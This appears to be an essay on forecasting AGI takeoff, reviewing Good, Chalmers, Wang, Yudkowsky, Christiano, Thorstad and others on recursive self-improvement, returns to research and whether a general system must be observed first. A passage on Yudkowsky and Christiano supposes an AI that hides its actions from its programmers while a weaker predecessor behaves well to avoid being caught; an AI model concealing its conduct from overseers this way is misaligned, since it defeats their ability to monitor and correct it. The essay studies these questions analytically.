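# Forecasting AGI takeoff without a general intelligence to observe: what evidence can substitute

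## What takeoff means and what counts as a system to observe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and perform well across roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. People have forecast how takeoff would go since the 1960s, and for most of that time they had no general system to study. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the best-known forecast and one of the oldest. It predicted how such a machine would behave before anyone knew how to build one.

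Half a century later, forecasters were in much the same position. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) reviewed predictions about AGI and found little consensus on what would follow its creation. They wrote that more agreement would be very surprising, because no similar event had ever occurred.

### Good's argument

Good needed only one paragraph, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both quote in full. It comes to this:

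1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines design better ones in turn, and machine intelligence runs far ahead of ours.

Good supposed a machine that beats people at everything, which doesn't require claiming that one can be built. By definition, such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines. Whether runaway improvement would follow is an empirical question, because it depends on how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. Good had no such machine to observe, but he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

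Chalmers spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. If humans designed the first machine, and it designs better than humans do, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, which gives a series of increasingly intelligent machines. Their intelligence could still stay below a fixed limit, though. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine improves on its designer, but none reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10% better than its designer, the score passes 1,000 within 25 generations. To get the second pattern, Good needs a further premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers later called this the proportionality thesis (Yudkowsky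 quotes it).

The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, attacks nearly the same step of the argument. He argues that having the intelligence to do a task is different from being able to improve your intelligence at that task. He pointed out that people had improved the deep learning algorithms of the time, with difficulty, and that the algorithms had not improved themselves. The objection only partly works against Good's own wording, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at AI research by definition. It has more force against a machine that only equals people, and it leaves open how much progress any amount of research talent would produce.

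### Takeoff and the terms around it

Chalmers also uses three levels of machine intelligence to mark the range that takeoff covers. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his version of the argument, AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something like a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research prevents it.

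A forecast of AGI's date is about when AI in this sense arrives, while a forecast of takeoff is about what happens afterward. A person can be wrong about one and right about the other. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None had been built by then, but that is almost no evidence about whether such a machine would set off an explosion. A person can also expect AGI to arrive late and takeoff to be fast. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet he thought it not unreasonable to expect the step from AI+ to AI++ within years.

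An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that AI systems drive by improving AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. "Takeoff" itself refers only to how far ability rises, so if human researchers did all the work of taking AI from human level to far beyond it, that would be a takeoff without an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds a timescale, defining an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

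Two other ideas often go by the same name. The first is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but no better. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the two after that take six months and three months. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers treats this as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, though the two would reinforce each other. The second idea is a general economic speedup, which Yudkowsky sets aside on similar grounds. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy of software copies of human brains and got a doubling time of months, even though no agent in the model was smarter than a person.

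Recursive self-improvement is the process in which one or more AI systems produce better AI, which in turn produces better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from AI helping human engineers to AI doing all the work, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system. He includes cases where the gains soon taper off. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) follows an older, stricter usage, in which a system must expand its capacity to improve and not only its performance on tasks. In both usages, an intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, so observing the process is not the same as observing an explosion.

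### Whether, how fast and how far

A takeoff forecast may concern whether improvement accelerates, how fast it goes, or where it stops. People often treat these as one question, partly because the word "explosion" suggests an answer to all three. In his paragraph, Good mostly addresses whether improvement accelerates. He gives no rate, and about the stopping point he says only that human intelligence "would be left far behind". *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), likewise reads Good as concerned mainly with how the explosion begins.

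Much recent work on whether improvement accelerates focuses on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling also takes more work because researchers find the easy improvements early. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice the work, but the workforce has also doubled, so the pace holds steady. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only about 1.4 times the work and arrives in roughly 70% of the time. If r is one half, it takes four times the work and twice as long. As Chan and colleagues state, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

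Anyone who forecasts acceleration has to say what is accelerating. r tracks efficiency, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord notes that a runaway in efficiency is strictly a "labour explosion", in which AI systems do more and more work without necessarily getting smarter. Intelligence is also hard to measure because, as Everitt and colleagues note, citing Walsh, growth that looks explosive on one scale can look like a straight line on another, such as a logarithmic one.

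How fast a process grows is a separate question from whether it grows. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a case from physics, which he insists is a simple process to start from and not an analogy. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought the first human-made nuclear reactor to the point where its reaction sustained itself. Such a reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to through fission, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products, and the pile needed them to get k above 1. If k had been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction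 grows in both cases, with the same k, but the speeds differ by a factor of about 1,200.

The lag before the next round made the difference. Ord calls the corresponding quantity for AI the generation time, which is the time one loop takes, from an AI system to the better one it helps build. Software loops can be short because developers can put an improved system to work almost immediately, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. "Hard takeoff", an informal name for the fastest scenarios, implies a short loop as well as high returns.

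A piece of evidence can bear on one forecast but not on others. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a new run of that length, there could be at most about four generations a year, which would limit speed. Developers may get around part of this limit by improving a model they have already trained. But the length of a training run can't be used to predict whether the fifth generation will gain more than the fourth did, or how many generations there could be before the gains run out.

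Almost nobody thinks improvement can continue without limit. Chalmers expects physics to rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, describes one such limit. If a society of AI systems kept converting a fixed amount of matter into better computers, the conversion would end once the matter had become the best computer that physics allows. This argument doesn't show whether any system will approach that limit, or how fast.

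*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses separate parameters in its simulation for the initial speed-up, for r and for the distance to the limits of software, so readers can see which part of the forecast a weak input affects. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one author explained that the estimates of the limits came from asking people how far efficiency could go beyond the level of the brain. He called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the simulation should have given that parameter a much wider range. If he is right, readers should trust the model less on how far improvement goes, but they have no new reason to doubt its value of r.

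### Minimal adaptivity

AGI itself would qualify as a system to observe, but a forecaster who waits for it may have very little time left to forecast. The debate has therefore centred on a weaker requirement, minimal adaptivity, which is a system's ability to improve, through its own experience, at tasks its makers did not specifically build it for.

A pocket calculator beats any person at long division, but it does not get better with use.

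A classifier whose training has ended is a less obvious case. One such program sorts photographs of skin lesions into harmless and suspicious. It learned from a great many examples during training, but its developers then froze it, so sorting new photographs doesn't change it. If next year's version is better, it will be because the developers trained it again.

Suppose an agent is given a game it has never played. It loses its first dozen matches, learns which moves get punished, and wins more often than not by the fiftieth match, without any engineer modifying it. This agent is minimally adaptive even if it still plays worse than a bright child, because the definition sets no level of skill. The agent also doesn't have to improve the way it learns, so a minimally adaptive system can fall well short of recursive self-improvement. The condition about unfamiliar tasks does exclude some impressive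 learners, such as a chess program that improves by playing against itself but can do nothing else.

The idea draws heavily on the work of the AGI researcher Pei Wang. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how quickly its problem-solving ability grows rather than by its current level. Otherwise, they argued, calculators and sorting algorithms would count as intelligent in their own domains. Many AI researchers would reject that definition of intelligence, but the disagreement hardly matters for takeoff, because takeoff is a claim about growth, and a calculator has no growth of its own to study.

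The main awkward case is a language model that picks up a new task from its instructions while its parameters stay fixed.

### Direct and substitute evidence

Direct evidence about takeoff comes from measuring a general, adaptive AI system or the improvement loop it takes part in. Substitute evidence is anything else people use to forecast how such a system would behave. Fermi had both kinds of evidence for his reactor. Before it ran, he calculated from what he knew about neutrons and uranium that it should reach the critical point between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Later, as the team drew the control rod out in steps, his instruments showed the neutron level rising and settling after each step until the last, when it kept rising.

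Substitute evidence can be excellent. Fermi had no earlier reactor to go by, but he correctly predicted which pull of the control rod would make the chain reaction self-sustaining, because he understood the reactor's parts. Yudkowsky, who recounts this example, says that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well, and he doesn't expect predictions about AI to be that precise.

Substitute evidence about takeoff is more varied. Some is theoretical, like Good's paragraph. Some comes from evolution, human learning, or narrow systems, meaning AI built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Forecasters also draw on history through a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. The usual difficulty is agreeing on what counts as similar.

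Even direct evidence can leave r unknown. One common measurement is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work or a laboratory's progress. Another is a capability index, a single score per model that combines its results on many benchmarks. If a laboratory found that AI had doubled the pace of its research, that would be a measurement of the loop itself (provided the AI was general and adaptive enough to count), but it wouldn't determine r, because a one-time doubling is compatible with progress that later speeds up or dies down.

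The observation requirement is the claim that nobody can forecast takeoff responsibly until there is a system with minimal adaptivity to observe. This requirement is modest, since a clumsy agent learning an unfamiliar game would satisfy it even if AGI were still decades away.

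## Must a general system be observed before its takeoff can be forecast?

Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, who each led projects to build AGI, come closest to saying that a general system must be observed before its takeoff can be forecast. Both argued that people would learn how to handle AGI largely by working with early versions of it. But that claim is about safety, and both forecast takeoff without waiting for a system to observe.

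### Learning from early systems

Goertzel made his case in a 2010 essay on the IEET website. He was responding to what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. The idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction, and it assumes that a hard takeoff is fairly likely. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds with high confidence. He proposed that researchers build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they think and behave, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build an AGI capable of a hard takeoff or to pause.

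Goertzel's plan to build early-stage AGIs and study them depends on a takeoff forecast. If an artificial toddler could improve itself explosively, it would be reckless to build one to see what happens. Goertzel anticipated this objection but didn't share the fear. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He may have been right, but he couldn't have learned this from early-stage AGIs, because his case for building them relied on it.

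In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommend developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before there is so much technical infrastructure that people with little concern for ethics can rush ahead by brute force. They also recommend keeping the early stages of recursive self-improvement relatively slow, with people closely involved, and advancing AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 IEET essay, Goertzel and Richard Loosemore called Good's vision "quite plausible".

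Wang put more weight on experience. In his 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, he argued that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so its designers can't determine its behaviour in advance and have to educate it. He expected people to learn how to do that mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", much as many parents learn to bring up children. He also held that people must know how to build an AGI before they can know how to make one safe.

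Wang didn't apply this reasoning to takeoff, where it would lead to something close to the observation requirement. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, he, Liu and Dougherty separate a system's beliefs and skills from the built-in mechanism it learns with. Nobody can predict the beliefs and skills from the design alone, because experience shapes them. But the designers specify the mechanism, so they can still understand it in principle however much the system has learned. How fast the system learns depends largely on the mechanism, so on this view theory can address takeoff before anyone has a finished AGI.

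The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a broader objection to forecasting in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, and takeoff is relevant only as one of the things that probability depends on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident inductively, from the records of many similar drivers, but there is no reference class of AI-caused extinctions. Scientists can deduce much of the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but no theory of AI and society is nearly as reliable. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses expressed as numbers. Whatever their record on other questions, forecasters have no series of similar events on which to show that they are good at this one.

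All of this applies to takeoff too, but it doesn't show that a general system must be observed before its takeoff can be forecast. One minimally adaptive system would be a reference class with a single member, and a forecaster who had watched it would still need a theory or a judgement to predict how the next system would behave. Observing it would mainly give theorists something to test their theories on.

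### Wang's four types of system

Wang, Liu and Dougherty suppose that someone can score a general-purpose system's problem-solving ability at time t, and they call the score S(t). They identify intelligence with the rate at which the score rises, S′(t). This gives them four types of system:

- **B-type:** S(t) is constant, so the rate is zero. All traditional computer programs belong here, including some that people call AI.
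- **P-type:** S(t) rises toward a ceiling, and the rate falls toward zero. They put most machine learning algorithms in this group.
- **G-type:** S(t) rises in a straight line without limit, because the rate is a positive constant. They count many AGI projects here, including their own reasoning system, NARS.
- **R-type:** S(t) and its rate both grow exponentially.

A B-type program that starts with a high score can beat a G-type system for a long time, and can beat a P-type system forever if its score is above that system's ceiling. Scores from a single day are therefore weak evidence of a system's type. Wang and colleagues rank the types only by how fast they learn, from B-type at the bottom to R-type at the top. Only an R-type system would produce what they call a singularity, in which people can no longer understand the machines even in principle.

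*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* reports no "convincing evidence" that an R-type system is possible. According to Wang and colleagues, the exponential growth figures often cited by people who expect a singularity never concern the ability of a single system that improved itself. They also doubt that there are many levels of intelligence above the human one. A machine on a higher level would need a completely different thinking mechanism that is better suited to adaptation. They have seen no solid evidence for one, though they don't rule it out. Improving the mechanism by trying many designs and keeping the best is risky and usually takes unrealistic amounts of time and computing. Evolution improved minds this way, but slowly, and a bad change usually killed the animal that carried it. They hypothesize that intelligence has an upper limit not much above the human level.

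The argument depends mostly on that limit, because a takeoff doesn't require any single system to be R-type. Suppose an AGI gains one point a month and after ten months builds a successor that gains two points a month. Ten months later, the successor builds one that gains four. Each machine improves at a constant rate, but after 30 months the score has risen by 70 points, where the first machine alone would have gained 30. A ceiling on intelligence would stop the rate from continuing to rise with each successor, but Wang and colleagues offer that ceiling as a hypothesis.

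It is also unclear how a ceiling on the mechanism would limit the rate. They accept that more computing power can raise a system's score. If the same mechanism ran on a computer ten times as fast, it would presumably learn more in a month, and the line would be steeper even though the thinking was no better.

How high a system's rate of learning can go is an empirical question, so defining intelligence as that rate can't settle it. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher adopts to guide a project. Treating intelligence as a rate of learning is a working definition.

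### How long someone would have to watch

Even if a minimally adaptive system existed, it would be hard to tell from its early scores which of the rising curves it was on. Suppose, using invented formulas, that the P-type score is 10 + 10(1 − e^(−t/10)), the G-type score is 10 + t, and the R-type score is 10e^(0.1t). All three start at 10 and initially rise at a rate of one point per unit of time.

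| Time t | P-type (saturating) | G-type (linear) | R-type (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 15 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 20 | 27.2 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 30 | 73.9 |

At t = 2, the highest and lowest scores are 0.4 points apart, too close for a test with an error of one point to separate. By t = 20, the difference is obvious. A B-type system would still score 10, so a short trial can show that a system is learning at all, which is enough to establish minimal adaptivity. But a takeoff forecast depends on whether the learning speeds up, and a short trial doesn't show that.

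Making a test four times as precise only halves the time a forecaster must wait to tell the curves apart. Early on, the exponential curve rises above the straight line by about t²/20, and the saturating curve falls below it by about the same amount. If the test has an error of one point, the gap matches the error at about t = 4.5. If the error is a quarter of a point, the gap matches it at about t = 2.2.

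Even a long record can't show how far the growth will go. Take a fourth system that grows almost exponentially at first but has a ceiling of 1,000 points. At t = 20 it scores 69.5, close to the R-type system's 73.9. At t = 100 it has levelled off just below 1,000, while the R-type system has passed 220,000.

So the observation requirement, taken literally, is too weak. A stronger version would rule out forecasting takeoff until the curves have visibly separated, but the system keeps improving in the meantime. The R-type score doubles by about t = 6.9. A forecaster who recognises the curve at t = 4.5 has 2.4 units of time before that happens, which is about ten weeks if the units are months and a little over two days if they are days. The scores are identical in both cases. Whether waiting leaves enough time to act therefore depends on the speed of takeoff, which the forecaster doesn't yet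 know.

### When the first observation comes too late

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful. But they add that governments still have to prioritize among risks and, for example, don't worry much about an alien invasion. Yudkowsky takes the possibility of late evidence much more seriously and concludes that people have to reason about AGI before they can observe it.

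Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about when AGI will arrive, but its argument also applies to observing AI systems. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and he argues that no event will do the same for AGI. If he is right, people could observe an adaptive system and still disagree about whether it counted as general. Goertzel and Pitt, who are on the other side of the debate, give some support for this. They describe a workshop where a dozen AGI experts looked for tests to distinguish narrow systems from partial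 progress toward AGI and reached no definitive conclusions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a written discussion of takeoff speed that began with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be AI that is merely very powerful. Yudkowsky agrees that each system will have weaker predecessors, but denies that they must appear long before it or have much effect. He gives the example of the first working nuclear reactor, which had an almost-working predecessor about an hour earlier.

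His main example is an AI that can hide everything it does from its programmers. Perhaps two hours earlier, there was an AI that could hide only 95%. The earlier AI wouldn't try anything, because it would expect to be caught, so its operators would be pleased to see a well-behaved system. This is a worse problem for the observation requirement than late evidence, because the forecaster has a general, adaptive system to study and the record still contains no warning.

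Yudkowsky describes such stories as possibilities that nobody has ruled out. He uses them to show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, and says his own view doesn't depend on any one of them. The stories show that waiting could fail, but not how likely that is, which depends on how likely a takeoff in hours is compared with one over several years. If takeoff takes years, waiting for the first observation does little harm. The too-late argument is a good reason to want a theory of takeoff, but it doesn't provide one or make a bad one more reliable.

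Yudkowsky thinks he has at least part of such a theory, drawn from how minds work and how human intelligence evolved. Chalmers and the philosopher David Thorstad disagree about how much arguments of this kind can establish. Yudkowsky's theory makes fairly limited predictions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether he had predicted, around 2008 to 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered that no predictions especially came to mind, and that on his model this wasn't particularly something he was supposed to know.

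That answer is consistent, because a theory can predict where a process ends without predicting its stages, as when someone knows that a dropped glass will break but not into which pieces. But if a theory of takeoff predicts little about the years before takeoff, other people have few chances to find out that it is wrong while the knowledge would still be useful.

### Partial evidence and partial confidence

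Other forecasters acknowledge that nobody has seen a takeoff but still forecast one, with less confidence. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that there is a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Wang objected that Muehlhauser's group had assumed a speculative kind of AGI that nobody would build. Muehlhauser replied that their definition covered a very broad range of systems, including Wang's kind. Wang answered that such a broad definition includes designs too different for any non-trivial conclusion to apply to them all. Without a system to observe, forecasters risk analyzing a specific design that nobody builds or, if they try to cover every design, making claims too general to give a rate of improvement.

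In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argued that people invent new mechanisms and concepts very easily, so they should test them on subjects they already know well and use the ones that pass when they turn to something unfamiliar. By this standard, a theory used to forecast takeoff should be tested against observations, but these can come from its other applications rather than from AGI. The standard favours economics over a new theory of cognition, but the familiar ideas may leave out whatever is different about AGI.

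Christiano says in advance what a slow takeoff would look like, then asks how far a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he considers this more likely than not. The abrupt jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans is an apparent counterexample. He explains it by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers will be. He adds that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much one can infer about intelligence from the jump.

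An example with invented numbers shows the limit. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI progress will be smooth, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that, if progress will be smooth, there is a 25% chance that Christiano's explanation is correct and fully accounts for the jump. The probability of the jump, given smooth progress, was then at least 25%. Even if the jump was certain under the rival view, it was at most four times as likely under that view, so the odds of smooth progress fall to no lower than 1 to 1. The person's forecast of smooth progress can therefore drop from 80% to 50%, but no lower.

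Yudkowsky complained that Christiano never justified his starting point. In Yudkowsky's summary, Christiano argued that the past case was different and so doesn't apply, which lets forecasters go back to assuming smooth progress. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance and wanted Christiano to derive a specific curve linking AI technology to its effects. The calculation partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint, since it limits the update but takes the 80% as given.

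A forecast made with partial confidence can still span a wide range of probabilities. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a range of probabilities that he considers reasonable. He allows 0.1 to 0.9 for the first step, 0.1 to 0.9 for the second, in which AI bootstraps itself to higher intelligence, and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 73%, so these ranges rule out little except confident predictions.

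### The requirement applies to sceptics too

Nielsen's lower limit matters as much as his upper one. A probability much above 0.9 ignores the chance of some bottleneck that nobody understands yet, and he argues that a probability much below 0.1 would take deep insight into why bootstrapping is impossible. Likewise, if forecasters must observe a minimally adaptive system before they can responsibly predict takeoff, they must also observe one before they can responsibly predict that takeoff won't happen.

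Wang, Liu and Dougherty would not meet this requirement, because their denial that an R-type system can exist rests on their account of intelligence, and they had no finished AGI whose growth they could measure. They aren't being inconsistent, since they never state the requirement. But a reader who accepts it can't also cite them as evidence that takeoff won't happen.

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people should be more sceptical of an intelligence explosion because none has occurred in the sixty years since Good's paper. Most of those years provide very little evidence against Good's prediction, because nobody had built the machine it was about.

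El Louadi's more recent evidence is more relevant. He reports that experiments on self-improvement produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers originated every major change in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025. He also reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The MMLU comparison is weak because scores can't exceed 100, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The levelling-off is better evidence, at least about the systems in those experiments. But El Louadi also calls current models narrow, and if their failures are evidence against takeoff, he has to accept that their successes could be evidence for it.

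A strict requirement to observe a general system first would rule out forecasts of slow takeoff as well as fast takeoff. Sceptics can reply that, in most forecasting, predicting that a trend will continue takes less evidence than predicting a break in it. But takeoff forecasts are about what happens once AI systems can do the research themselves, and people did nearly all of the work behind the past trend. Extending that trend into a period when machines do the work is therefore also an assumption about systems that nobody has observed.

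### Preparing without a confident forecast

Someone without a forecast still has to decide what to do. Goertzel objected that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. *Is AI scary?* (Dechter, 2013), a short post by an AI researcher who wasn't remotely worried, summarizes the opposite view, which the philosopher Huw Price had put forward in the *New York Times*. Price held that the possible danger makes the singularity important whether or not it is likely enough to deserve study for its own sake.

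A rough forecast of takeoff can be good enough to decide which precautions to take. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss in a fast takeoff. It is worth buying if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 1%. A precaution that costs $50 million and prevents the same loss is worth buying only if the probability is above 50%. Someone who puts the probability between 2% and 30% has a poor forecast but can still see that the first precaution is worth buying and the second isn't. Below 1%, even the first isn't worth buying, which is the point of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with alien invasions. They recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an equally unprecedented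 situation.

All this assumes that preparation works. El Louadi doubts it, writing that governance mechanisms for superintelligence are impossible to design without a superintelligence to govern. Wang said much the same to Muehlhauser about safety methods. Muehlhauser answered that most of the problems on his published list of open problems in AI safety didn't require knowing how to build an AGI. One was to work out what people actually want, so that someone could instruct a machine to pursue it, though he didn't claim that this would be enough.

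Some preparation also has to come early because events might move quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make a series of consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions. Institutions that take years to set up would have to exist before such a period began, even if nobody could predict its start.

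Observation may come too late for international limits on AGI, even without a fast takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt imagine an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. They argue that governments wouldn't agree to a ban before this moment, because they would have to give up profitable narrow systems that nobody can clearly distinguish from early AGI. Afterward, they argue, countries would see too much benefit in AGI for a ban to hold, and negotiations would move more slowly than the technology. The one exception they saw was if severe technical bottlenecks stalled development after the Sputnik moment, which might give governments time to negotiate treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

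## What theory can establish without an observed case

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is the easiest to check because he wrote it as a chain of premises and listed ways to resist each one. The equivalence premise is that human-level AI will arrive. The extension premise is that it will soon lead to AI above human level (AI+), and the amplification premise is that AI+ will soon lead to AI far above human level (AI++). A forecaster can assess part of this argument without measurements.

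### From human-level AI to AI++

Chalmers argues for the equivalence premise from things that already exist. His first argument is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would be AI. His second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. These arguments support the possibility of human-level AI but give little basis for predicting when it will arrive. Chalmers put the probability that it will arrive before 2100 at over one half.

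The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software has the same problem, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original brain. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, as is almost any program. He thinks that if brain copies came first, they would help researchers find an extendible method.

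Most of Chalmers's amplification premise follows from definitions. It requires every machine in the series to create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. The one factual claim behind this is the proportionality thesis, which says that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can design something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could design. Chalmers calls this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument.

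The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, that takes 49 generations when each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, and 12 when each is 50% more intelligent.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume a single scale of intelligence, since many people doubt that there is one. It requires only some skill, such as programming, where any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with that skill. If the skill explodes, so does anything that reliably rises with it. But forecasters would still have to show that machines with ever greater programming skill would also get better at science, strategy, or whatever else they are forecasting.

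He gives only a few lines of evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's abilities by more than 10%. He adds that relatively small differences in design ability seem to matter a lot even among people, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. He grants that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thinks one is more likely to fail because people or machines choose not to build successors.

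### How much the Turing example supports

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the Turing example isn't enough to support this claim. It comes from the first years of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, and sceptics don't deny that returns can be high early on. If proportionality has to hold for 49 generations, an example from the beginning is poor evidence that it will still hold at the thirtieth.

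He also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, as his own reformulation allows. But then Turing's computers would need some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any. If they had none, the example doesn't contain even one full turn of the loop. Thorstad's objections undermine the evidence Chalmers offers for the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that the thesis is false.

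Thorstad takes his opponents to predict that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so they must expect faster growth. He thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold up a whole process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

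To support the last of these, he notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent over that period, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings.

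The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear to be. As Ord points out, chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially on the more basic measure. Neither scale measures how good the program would be at designing AI, which is what proportionality is about.

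### Effort divided by difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit.

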